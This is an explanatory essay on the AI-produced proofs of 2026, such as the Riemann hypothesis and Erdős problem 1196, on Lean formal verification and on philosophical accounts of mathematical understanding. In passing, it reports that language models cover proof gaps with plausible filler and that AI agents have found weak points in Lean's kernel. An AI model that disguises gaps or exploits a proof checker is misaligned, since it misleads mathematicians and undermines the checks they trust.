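# Do AI proofs of hard open problems give mathematical understanding, and what do they imply for trusting AI in science?

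## What has AI proved, and what is in dispute?

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can now write long mathematical arguments and the computer code to check them. Mathematicians argue more about what the results are worth than about whether they are correct. Some of the proofs are short enough to read, and experts have improved them. Others exist mainly as computer files so long that nobody has read them through, and it is unclear how much anyone has learned from them beyond the fact that a statement is true.

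### Conjectures, theorems and proofs

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved or refuted. Once proved, it becomes a theorem. Examples alone never prove a conjecture, because a pattern can hold for the first billion numbers and fail at the next one. A single counterexample refutes it, however much evidence supported it before.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good example of what changes when a conjecture becomes a theorem. Primes are the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide, and they thin out as numbers grow. Write $\pi(x)$ for the number of primes up to $x$. A smooth formula, $\mathrm{Li}(x)=\int_2^x dt/\ln t$, predicts this number well: up to one million there are 78,498 primes, and the formula overshoots by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error always stays small, in the sense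 that for some constant $C$ and every $x \ge 2$

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x .$$

Mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis for so long that they built on it before it was proved. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) points to hundreds of published results that were proved only on the assumption that it is true. Now that the hypothesis is proved, all of these results hold.

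### Informal and formal proofs

Nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks are informal proofs, which are arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, written to convince and inform other mathematicians. For example, here is an informal proof that the product of two odd numbers is odd. Every odd number is one more than an even number, so we can write the two numbers as $2a+1$ and $2b+1$. Their product is $4ab+2a+2b+1 = 2(2ab+a+b)+1$, which is also one more than an even number and therefore odd.

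Even this argument leaves out details that any reader can supply, such as the rule that lets us multiply out the brackets. In a research paper the gaps are much wider, and accepting the paper means trusting that the author could fill them. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that experts may need months of explanation before they trust a long proof. In the same article, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, adds that language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler and, unlike a colleague, have no reputation to lose by being wrong.

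A formal proof has no such gaps. It sets out every step in a logical language, so that a program can check it. The software in which people (and now AI systems) write and check formal proofs is a proof assistant, and the one most mathematicians use is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released as open-source code in 2013. In Lean the claim about odd numbers looks like this:

```
theorem odd_times_odd (m n : ℕ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
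    Odd (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, rfl⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, rfl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨2 * a * b + a + b, by ring⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if $m$ and $n$ are odd, so is their product. The three lines after it are the proof. The first two introduce $a$ and $b$. The last gives the number $2ab+a+b$ and calls a routine named `ring` to do the algebra, working out the small steps that the prose version left to the reader.

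The definition of "odd" comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, where people review every addition. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts the library at over two million lines, covering most of undergraduate and a good part of graduate mathematics. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks whether each logical step in the proof is valid. A sound kernel would reject any false step, even if the `ring` routine or a language model that wrote the whole file were faulty. But the kernel is also software, and AI agents have been good at finding its weak points. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean, so that users can check the same proof with more than one.

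A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement being proved is the one people meant, so a person has to judge that. People had already done this work for the Riemann hypothesis. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report writing the statement into Mathlib when no proof of it existed.

Formalisation, the translation of a statement or an informal proof into a proof assistant's language, used to be too laborious for most research. A blog post, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper on fluid flow. OpenAI's system did it in 17 hours. The comparison is rough, because it assumes that a research page takes 20 times the effort of a textbook page and treats an hour of a company's computing as equivalent to an hour of one person's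 work. But formalisation does now take much less work, including for ordinary mathematicians. Taylor, who calls himself probably the worst student in his Lean course, found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that AI-written formalisations of his own papers were correct.

### The results of 2026

The list gives the main results in order. "AI agents" are copies of a model that carry out a task on their own.

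- April: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, working from a prompt by the amateur Liam Price, produced the first proof of Erdős problem 1196, a 1966 conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, as Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, relate.
- May: An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which limited how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published a shorter version that people had checked.
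- 19 July: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample, found by an AI model, to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which held that a polynomial map can always be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere.
- 8 September: OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the speed becomes infinite at some point, as Quanta Magazine reports in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.
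- October: OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and three of those without any have since been withdrawn over a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean.
- 20 November: Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, which the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified as correct the next day.

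The unit distance disproof, in the version by Alon and colleagues, takes up a few pages, and a number theorist can read it in an afternoon or so. The Riemann proof is much longer, though it has since shrunk to about 76,000 lines of Lean (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The prose accounts of it available by early December still left parts of the argument unproved.

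### Four questions that people run together

If one person says that AI "has solved" the Riemann hypothesis and another replies that it has not "really" done so, they may be answering different questions. There are at least four: whether the theorem is true, whether people are justified in accepting it, whether people understand why it holds, and whether the machine understands it.

Someone can be justified in accepting a true answer without understanding it. A student types 131 × 137 into a pocket calculator and reads off 17,947. The answer is true, and the student is justified in accepting it, because calculators hardly ever get a multiplication wrong and a second one would show the same figure. But suppose someone claims the answer is four million. Buzzard, who uses this example in Roytburg's article, can reject that without a calculator because both factors are odd, so their product cannot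 be even. A student who can only consult the calculator does not have that reason, and so lacks the understanding Buzzard has. Hardly anyone would say that the calculator understands multiplication either.

Truth, justification and understanding are distinct. A student who correctly guesses that a product is 17,947 has a true belief but no justification for it. A student who trusts a normally reliable calculator that developed a fault overnight has a justified belief that is false. A student who multiplies by hand, using a rule learnt by heart, can defend every digit without any idea why the rule works. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, raised roughly this last problem with the counterexample. He told Roytburg that one can check that it is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

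The Riemann hypothesis is known to be true. Readers have to judge the October manuscripts one by one, because many have no formal proof.

A person who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean check relies on the kernels, the computers that ran them and the experts who vetted the statement. Most people also rely on someone else's report that the check succeeded. Philosophers call this last kind of support testimony, which means accepting a claim on another's word without examining the reasons for it. Belief in human proofs often rests on testimony too, since most mathematicians who cite a long journal paper have not gone through it line by line and take the word of its referees. People who fully agree that the theorem is true still disagree about whether trusting a reported Lean check and trusting referees justify belief equally well.

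In certifying the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it and said they looked forward to the work that will help explain its new ideas. They evidently saw no conflict between being certain of the proof and still waiting for the explanation. Buzzard's test of understanding is whether you can "make it fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate the result from the idea. Probably no one could have passed that test for the Riemann proof on the day it was certified, but several people could pass it for Erdős problem 1196 within weeks.

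A calculator is a poor comparison for the AI, because no calculator has come up with a method that was new to experts. Alexeev and colleagues credit the output of GPT-5.4 Pro with suggesting their method, which they think mathematicians had overlooked since a 1935 paper by Erdős. If understanding a piece of mathematics means being able to do things with it, this is some evidence that the model understands the subject. It is weaker evidence if understanding also requires explaining the idea to others, which AI models have done with mixed results. Quanta Magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked with Alpöge on equations closely related to Navier–Stokes, described the first proof that a language model wrote for them as "the most horrendous I have ever read". But plenty of good mathematicians write badly, so bad exposition doesn't show a lack of understanding,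 and neither observation settles much by itself.

### Why the matter reaches beyond mathematics

A person can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it, and a proof that passes is as good as any other, even if its source was careless or deceptive. Within a day of the Riemann announcement, dozens of people had compiled the files on their own machines, without having to trust Alpöge or Claude. Several checking programs, written by different programmers in different programming languages, had also accepted the result.

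Most scientific claims can't be checked the way a proof can. Take the claim that a new drug lowers blood pressure. A reader of the paper can redo the arithmetic, but has to trust that the clinic measured the patients properly and that the researchers did not leave out patients whose results didn't fit. The main option for a reader who doubts the claim is another trial, which may take years. If an AI system proposed the drug or analysed the data, its success with theorems is some reason to think it capable, but doesn't give the reader a way to check this claim.

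Formal checking also works outside mathematics, wherever a claim follows logically from written assumptions. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* gives the example of showing that a set of computer security policies is consistent. But formal checking cannot establish whether the assumptions match the real world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as infinitely divisible, while real fluids consist of molecules, which is why Quanta Magazine sees no immediate practical consequence in the blow-up result. Lean can certify that the equations permit an infinite speed, but finding out how well they describe water still requires measuring water.

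## What is mathematical understanding?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to check far more cases than anyone would check by hand, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. The topologist William Thurston thought hardly any of them doubted the theorem. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he attributed the controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", in addition to the knowledge that the theorem is true.

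Mathematical understanding is a grasp of why a result holds, and it shows in abilities such as explaining, adapting and extending the proof. Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about what counts as a reason why a theorem holds, and about whether a single person has to grasp it.

### Two proofs of the same sum

The first $n$ whole numbers add up to $n(n+1)/2$. For $n=100$, for example, the total is 5,050.

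One way to prove this is by induction. We show that the formula is true for 1, and then that whenever it is true for some number $k$, it is also true for $k+1$. Its truth then passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on for ever. For $n=1$ the formula gives $1\cdot 2/2 = 1$, which is right. Now suppose that it holds for $k$, and add $k+1$ to both sides:

$$1+2+\dots+k+(k+1)=\frac{k(k+1)}{2}+(k+1)=\frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{2}.$$

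This is the same formula with $k+1$ in place of $k$, so the proof is complete.

The other way is to pair the terms. Call the sum $S$ and write it out twice, forwards and backwards:

$$\begin{aligned} S &= 1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) + n\\ S &= n + (n-1) + \dots + 2 + 1\end{aligned}$$

Every column adds up to $n+1$, and there are $n$ columns. So $2S = n(n+1)$, and halving gives the formula.

Both proofs are complete, but the induction doesn't show where $n(n+1)/2$ comes from, because it starts from a formula that somebody has already guessed. Pairing produces the formula, since each column adds up to $n+1$, there are $n$ columns, and we halve the total because we wrote the sum twice.

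Pairing also shows that the numbers only need to rise in equal steps. From one column to the next, the top number goes up by one step and the bottom number goes down by one step, so the total stays the same. In $3+7+11+\dots+(4n-1)$, each column adds up to $4n+2$, so the sum is $n(2n+1)$. With the squares $1+4+9$, the columns add up to 10, 8 and 10, so a reader can see why the method fails. Induction can prove the formula for a sum of squares, but someone has to supply the formula first.

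The induction does seem to explain why the sum always equals $n(n+1)/2$. When $n$ goes from $k$ to $k+1$, the sum and the expression both grow by exactly $k+1$. Since they start out equal and always grow by the same amount, they stay equal.

The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2010 that proofs by induction do not explain their results, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008, revised 2023) sets out the dispute that followed. Lange pointed out that an induction need not begin at 1. We could check the formula for 5, then show that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next and the previous ones. If ordinary induction explains, this version should too. But then the case $n=1$ helps to explain the case $n=5$ and vice versa, and explanations are not supposed to be circular. Alan Baker replied that the two inductions need not be equally explanatory.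 Miguel Hoeltje and colleagues rejected a different assumption they found in the argument, that a general statement explains its instances.

Baker's reply is plausible for this sum. The sum is built up from its first term, and an induction from 1 follows that order, unlike an induction from 5. The induction probably explains why the formula keeps holding as terms are added, but not why the sum has this formula rather than another.

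### What makes a proof explanatory

An explanatory proof shows both that a theorem is true and why. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". It also helps explain why mathematicians re-prove theorems already known to be true. The blog post *Re-proving theorems, and the trouble with incorrect proofs of true statements* (2013) mentions two common motives: the old proof may be too convoluted to explain anything, or it may rely on concepts foreign to the theorem.

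Mark Steiner started the modern debate in 1978. According to another post, *explanations of mathematical explanation*, he rejected two simple tests for whether a proof is explanatory. One was whether people can visualise the proof, which he thought too subjective, and the other was whether someone could have used it to discover the theorem. He proposed instead that an explanatory proof depends on a "characterising property", which sets something mentioned in the theorem apart from related things. If we change that property, the same proof should give a related theorem. The pairing proof passes this test, since changing the step from 1 to 4 immediately gave us a new formula. But Hafner and Mancosu, in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, describe an explanatory proof that they think Steiner's test cannot account for, and point out that some mathematical explanations are not proofs.

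Philip Kitcher holds that whether a proof explains depends on the rest of mathematics. In his view, we explain by unifying, which means deriving as much as possible of what we accept from a few argument patterns. A proof explains if it follows one of the patterns in the best such set. This account captures something that mathematicians like about general theories. It has trouble with our sum, though, because induction is about as widely reusable as a pattern can be, while pairing works only for equal steps. Kitcher can answer that a good pattern must also leave little to fill in freely, and that induction leaves too much to count.

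The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives a case that is harder to answer. The geometer Gregory Brumfiel worked with real closed fields, number systems that behave in algebra like the ordinary real numbers. A theorem lets mathematicians prove a statement for the real numbers by any method and then transfer it to all the other systems at once. Few methods are more unifying, but Brumfiel refused to use such proofs in his 1979 book because he thought they explained the result only for the real numbers.

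Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, starts from what strikes us about a theorem. One of his examples is a problem that the mathematician Paul Zeitz discusses. Pick a number $p$ at random between 0 and 1, make a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and toss it 2,000 times. How likely are exactly 1,000 heads? The answer is 1/2001, and it is the same for 0 heads, 1,999 heads or any other number. The direct proof works out, for $n$ tosses and $r$ heads,

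$$\int_0^1 \binom{n}{r}p^r(1-p)^{n-r}\,dp .$$

After repeated integration by parts, almost everything cancels, leaving $1/(n+1)$. The calculation is correct, but Zeitz complains that the answer appears "magically".

A better proof decides each toss by drawing another random number between 0 and 1 and calling the toss heads if that number is below $p$. This gives heads with probability $p$. Counting $p$ itself, we have now drawn $n+1$ numbers in the same way, and the number of heads is the number of later draws that fall below $p$. If we rank all the draws by size, $p$ is equally likely to be in any place, so every number of heads from 0 to $n$ is equally likely.

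The result is striking for its evenness, and this proof traces that to an evenness in the set-up. Lange proposes more generally that a proof explains a theorem when it uses the same kind of feature in the problem as the one that stands out in the result. Often the feature is a symmetry, but it need not be. For example, typing three digits in a line on a calculator's keypad (excluding zero) forwards and then backwards, as in 123321, gives sixteen possible numbers, all divisible by 37. Sixteen separate divisions would prove this but make it look like a coincidence. However, the digits always have the form $a$, $a+d$, $a+2d$, so the number is always $1221(91a+10d)$, which is divisible by 37 because $1221 = 3\times 11\times 37$.

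One worry is that different things strike different people. Lange replies that mathematicians largely agree about which proofs are "brute force", in that they feed everything into a calculation without picking out what matters. That is some reassurance, but the worry still applies to our sum. Pairing explains the formula if you notice that $n(n+1)/2$ is half a product, but the induction seems to explain it better if you notice that the totals 1, 3, 6, 10 grow by 2, 3, 4. This fits poorly with Lange's own argument against inductions.

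Even so, Lange's account is the easiest to apply to a new proof. We ask what is surprising about the theorem and then look for where the proof accounts for it. Lange also accepts that some theorems may have no explanation. So if a long proof seems to give no reason why its theorem holds, the proof may be at fault, or no such reason may exist.

### What people who understand can do

A person can know an explanatory proof without understanding it, because understanding requires being able to use the proof. For example, a student might recite the pairing proof perfectly from memory but get stuck when asked to sum $3+7+11+\dots$.

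A person can check every line of a proof and still not understand it. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people don't feel they have understood a proof until they see a purpose behind the order of its steps. Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes Poincaré with approval. In *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), he argues that to understand a piece of mathematics is to have certain abilities to reason with it. For a proof, these include the ability to justify each step and the ability to find the proof and others like it.

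Avigad has a good example of the difference. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, $1+4$ and $4+9$, and so is their product, $65 = 64+1$. This always happens, and one line of algebra proves it:

$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2)=(ac-bd)^2+(ad+bc)^2 .$$

Anyone can multiply out both sides and see that they agree, but this doesn't seem to explain where the identity comes from. The other proof uses complex numbers $a+bi$, where $i^2=-1$. It defines the norm of $a+bi$ as $(a+bi)(a-bi)$, which equals $a^2+b^2$. When $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, these norms are exactly the sums of two squares. Since $i$ and $-i$ are both square roots of $-1$, they behave identically in arithmetic, and a correct calculation stays correct if we swap them throughout. The norm of a product is therefore the product of the norms, and the theorem follows immediately.

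Following the argument about norms helps when the problem changes. Suppose we want to know whether the product of two numbers of the form $a^2+2b^2$ also has that form. Someone who knows only the identity has to guess a new one, while someone who has followed the argument can replace $i$ by a square root of $-2$ and keep the rest unchanged. For example, $3 = 1+2\cdot 1$ and $11 = 9+2\cdot 1$ have the product $33 = 25+2\cdot 4$.

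The philosopher Alison Hills reached a similar view in 2016, writing about understanding in general. On her account, understanding why something is so requires control of the link between the fact and its reason. This means you can explain the fact, give the right explanation in similar cases, and draw the conclusion yourself when given the reason. Hills therefore asks for more than correct performance. A calculating prodigy, for example, might instantly add up any list of evenly spaced numbers without knowing how. Avigad could credit the prodigy with some of the abilities that make up an understanding of sums, but Hills would presumably say that the prodigy does not understand why any of the answers are right.

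The main weakness of both accounts is that they leave open which abilities matter and how many a person needs. Avigad readily admits this for mathematical concepts. In his view, when teachers say that a student understands complex analysis, they mean roughly that the student can solve certain problems and use certain theorems, and which ones count depends on the context. A more practical difficulty is that people can imitate almost any single ability through drill. The best safeguard is probably to test them on problems they haven't seen before.

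### Feelings and degrees

The feeling of understanding can mislead, although many people would say that understanding is something you feel. Avigad mentions the "aha moment" that the proof with norms tends to produce, and Thurston calls understanding "an individual and internal matter" that is hard to communicate. Mathematicians were misled by the short proof of the four-colour theorem that Alfred Kempe published in 1879, which they accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a hole in it. Kempe's readers must have felt that they saw why four colours are enough, but they didn't. They had understood something, because Kempe's method does prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later built on it. We know this from how people used the method, since the feeling would have been the same if nothing in the proof had been worth saving.

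Understanding also comes in degrees, though not along a single scale. A person can understand prime numbers more or less well, but can also understand the same concept in different ways. Thurston illustrates this with the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. People can think of it as the slope of a tangent line, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, what the graph looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope, or a set of rules for manipulating symbols. Thurston remembers absorbing each of these as something new and then working to reconcile it with the others. He says the differences between them start to evaporate when someone turns them into precise formal definitions.

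An engineer who thinks in speeds and an analyst who thinks in approximations may each be able to do things the other can't. Thurston saw a similar difference when he presented one of his proofs at a workshop in 1980. He could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they could begin to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true. So when someone claims that one mathematician understands a proof better than another, we can ask what the first can do that the second can't.

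### What a community understands

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) retells Yehuda Rav's 1999 thought experiment about why mathematicians prove theorems. Rav imagined an oracle that could instantly tell whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would end mathematics, because the subject consists in "inventing methods, tools, strategies and concepts", which people invent while looking for proofs. On this view, a proof is worth more than the theorem it proves.

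Rav is right that proofs contain methods, but he undervalues simply knowing that a theorem is true. The results that rested on the Riemann hypothesis now hold, whether or not anybody understands its proof. Thurston grants that people sometimes want a theorem only to quote it. AI systems also give proofs, whereas Rav's oracle gives only answers. The AI proof of Erdős problem 1196, for example, contained a method that people were able to extract and use.

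Publishing a proof does not guarantee that anyone will take up its methods, as Thurston found early in his career. He worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Graduate students heard that Thurston was "cleaning it out" and chose other subjects, although plenty of good questions remained. Thurston partly blamed himself. His papers were correct, but they assumed a background that few readers had. He had also thought that other mathematicians mainly wanted answers, when they wanted to understand things for themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

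In his next field, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he did the opposite. He sent notes explaining his ways of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people and held back some of the theorems he could already prove, and the field thrived.

Thurston's comparison of the two fields is weak evidence for his explanation, because it relies on his own memory and the fields differed in more than his writing style. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked Thurston's essay, warned him against generalising from his own case, since he was "a mathematician of extraordinary power". Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, add that equally distinguished mathematicians have described how mathematics works very differently. But understanding can evidently be lost even when the proofs remain available, whether or not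 Thurston was right about the cause. The theorems about foliations stayed in print, yet by his account few people in 1994 still understood the subject as its experts had twenty years earlier.

This suggests that a community's understanding is more than what is in its library. The mathematician Benjamin Collas argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that each reader has to rebuild that understanding, and that a community's grasp of an idea is more than the sum of what its members grasp. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, also allow that a community can understand something collectively. Can a community understand something that no single member understands?

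The usual test case is the classification of finite simple groups. In algebra, a group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which doing one operation after another always gives an operation in the collection, and each operation can be undone by one in the collection. Simple groups are those that don't break down into smaller groups, and the classification lists all the finite ones. The proof runs to well over ten thousand pages. About a hundred authors wrote it over several decades, and probably none of them ever had all the details in mind.

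But a few specialists knew the overall plan of the classification of finite simple groups, and for most parts of the proof somebody could explain the argument and repair it if necessary. Together they could do this for more of the proof than any of them could alone. The part about quasithin groups turned out to have a serious gap after the project's leaders had announced that the proof was complete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in about 1,200 pages.

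If understanding consists of abilities, as Avigad thinks, there is no reason a group can't have it, and he explicitly says that communities can. A group's understanding includes knowing how the parts of a proof fit together, which a sceptic may overlook by treating "the group understands" as shorthand for many people who each understand a part. If a hundred authors had each mastered one chapter and never spoken to one another, nobody could have explained why the chapters together give a classification. So it seems right to say that a group can understand a proof that no member understands in full, provided that some members know the plan and can consult others who know the parts. This account doesn't cover a proof of which nobody understands any substantial part.

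### Signs of understanding

These accounts define understanding differently but largely agree on how to recognise it. The signs below can be observed from outside and apply to groups as well as individuals. No single sign is conclusive, because people can repeat a key idea without understanding it, and some excellent mathematicians cannot teach. Adapting a proof to an unfamiliar problem is probably the hardest sign to fake.

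- **Stating the key idea.** Someone who understands the pairing proof can say in a sentence that the columns all have the same total.
- **Saying where the proof uses each assumption.** The totals are equal because the numbers rise in equal steps, and the proof needs this nowhere else.
- **Simplifying the proof.** The sum is the number of terms multiplied by the average of the first and the last. Merely deleting redundant lines is weaker evidence, since a program can do that without any grasp of the idea.
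- **Adapting it to a new problem.** This includes seeing in advance that the method will work for $3+7+11+\dots$ and fail for the squares.
- **Teaching it.** The test is whether the pupils can then do these things themselves, including on sums that the teacher never showed them.

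## What have people learned from the AI proofs they could read?

Three of the results of 2026 were short enough for experts to work through within days: the proof of Erdős problem 1196, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. People then explained each result, simplified it and used it on other problems. The first two were arguments with an idea in them, but the counterexample was a formula, and people had to work out afterwards why it exists.

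### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of its members divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 100 to 199, because doubling the smallest gives 200. To compare the sizes of such sets, mathematicians add up $1/(a\ln a)$ over all the members $a$. Paul Erdős proved in 1935 that this total never exceeds a certain fixed number, whichever primitive set we choose. The primes have a total of about 1.637, and Jared Lichtman later proved that no primitive set has a larger one.

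Small members account for much of this, since the number 2 alone contributes 0.72. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least $x$, the total is at most 1 plus an error that tends to 0 as $x$ grows. Before 2026 the best bound was Lichtman's, at about 1.399. The bound can't be lower than 1, because some primitive sets of large numbers have totals as close to 1 as we like.

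Liam Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single short prompt on 13 April 2026. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes him as a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes and took another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

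The proof used Markov chains, which are random processes whose next step depends only on their current state. Here the process starts at a number and keeps dividing it until it reaches 1. For example, $12=2\times2\times3$, so $\ln 12=\ln 2+\ln 2+\ln 3$. Dividing these three terms by $\ln 12$ gives three probabilities that add up to 1. From 12, the process goes to 4 (dividing by 3) with probability $\ln 3/\ln 12$, or 44%, and to 6 (dividing by 2) or 3 (dividing by 4) with probability $\ln 2/\ln 12$, or 28%, each. In general, the process divides $n$ by each prime power $p^k$ that divides it with probability $\ln p/\ln n$.

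Each number on such a walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can meet a primitive set at most once. Alexeev and colleagues give a version of the proof that treats the walks as a flow, like water running from large numbers down to their divisors. We can set up the flow so that almost exactly $1/(n\ln n)$ passes through each number $n$. Water that has passed through one member of the set never reaches another. If all the members are at least $x$, this water must later drop below $x$, and a calculation shows that the total flow past $x$ is about 1. So for some constant $C$,

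$$\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{a\ln a}\le 1+\frac{C}{\ln x}.$$

Earlier work on primitive sets had relied on a different walk, although nobody described it that way at the time. This walk always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Alexeev and colleagues note that an argument using only this rule loses a factor of about 1.78, which helps explain why choosing the divisor at random helps. Everything in the new walk was familiar to number theorists, including the weights, which come from a function that Hans von Mangoldt introduced in the nineteenth century. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that the link between Markov processes and the structure of whole numbers "goes well beyond" this one problem.

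The blog post *21st Century Mathematics* (2026) reports that within two days of Price's prompt, the proof had been checked in Lean and Tao had found a simpler one. It also says that people then made ten attempts to get a proof from this and other chatbots. Eight failed, and the other two succeeded only after mathematicians gave hints. Price was evidently lucky, but that doesn't affect the value of the proof he got.

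Lichtman, Tao, Price and five others wrote the paper that followed. It proves a second conjecture from 1966, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next, and a corrected form of a conjecture by Banks and Martin that had been a unifying goal for the subject. It also gives a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes. Other mathematicians extended the method to polynomials and permutations. The paper also identifies a problem to which the method doesn't seem to apply. In that problem, the members of the set are real numbers that only have to avoid coming close to multiples of one another, so there is no comparable system of divisors for a walk to follow.

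### The unit distance problem

Given $n$ points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly $2n$. In 1946 Erdős got more pairs from a grid by choosing a different distance and rescaling the grid so that this distance becomes the unit. For example, $65=1+64=16+49$, so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of exactly $\sqrt{65}$.

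We can find such distances with the Gaussian integers, which are the complex numbers $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole numbers. They form a square grid, and some primes factor into mirror-image pairs of them, such as $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives $(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i$ or $(2+i)(3-2i)=8-i$, both of which are $\sqrt{65}$ from zero. With $t$ such primes, there are $2^t$ ways to choose one factor from each pair.

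But a longer distance needs a larger grid. If the primes are all roughly of size $T$, the grid needs about $T^t$ points, so each point has about $n^{\ln 2/\ln T}$ partners. To make $n$ larger we have to use more primes, and since there are only so many small ones, $T$ grows too and the exponent $\ln 2/\ln T$ falls towards zero. Erdős's grid therefore gives $n^{1+c/\ln\ln n}$ pairs, which grows only slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that no construction could reach $n^{1.01}$, or any other fixed power above 1, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper bound, from 1984, is of order $n^{4/3}$.

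OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer number systems. A number field is what we get by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions, and its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its elements. The Gaussian numbers have degree 2, and the numbers $a+bi+c\sqrt3+di\sqrt3$ have degree 4. In a field of degree $D$, a prime can split into as many as $D$ factors. Tao gives a rough calculation in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new:

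$$\text{partners per point}\approx 2^{Dt/2},\qquad n\approx T^{Dt/2}.$$

The number of partners is still $n^{\ln 2/\ln T}$. But now we can increase $n$ by raising the degree while keeping the same few primes, so $T$ and the exponent stay fixed.

This explains why experts missed the construction. The exponent no longer depends on $D$, so replacing the Gaussian integers with another fixed field gains nothing. Will Sawin points out in the paper by Alon and colleagues that there was therefore no apparent reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. One difficulty is that most of these fields lack unique factorisation into primes, which can cancel the gain. The model's proof controls this failure with infinite towers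 of fields that go back to work by Golod and Shafarevich.

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney at OpenAI checked the proof, and the company then sent it to outside experts, who soon simplified it. The model had used a large collection of primes, but Sawin saw that one is enough. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. Alon and colleagues call the model's handling of the primes "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

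Their version gives an exponent of about $1+6\times10^{-38}$, just enough to disprove the conjecture. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and reached 1.014114. One improvement was to allow primes that don't split completely, such as 2, 3 and 5, because the smallest primes that do are typically enormous. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) reports that calculations by Tseng gave 1.03158935. By early July the record was about 1.0358. Sawin also proved that this form of the argument can never give more than about 1.243, so closing the gap to $4/3$ would need a new argument.

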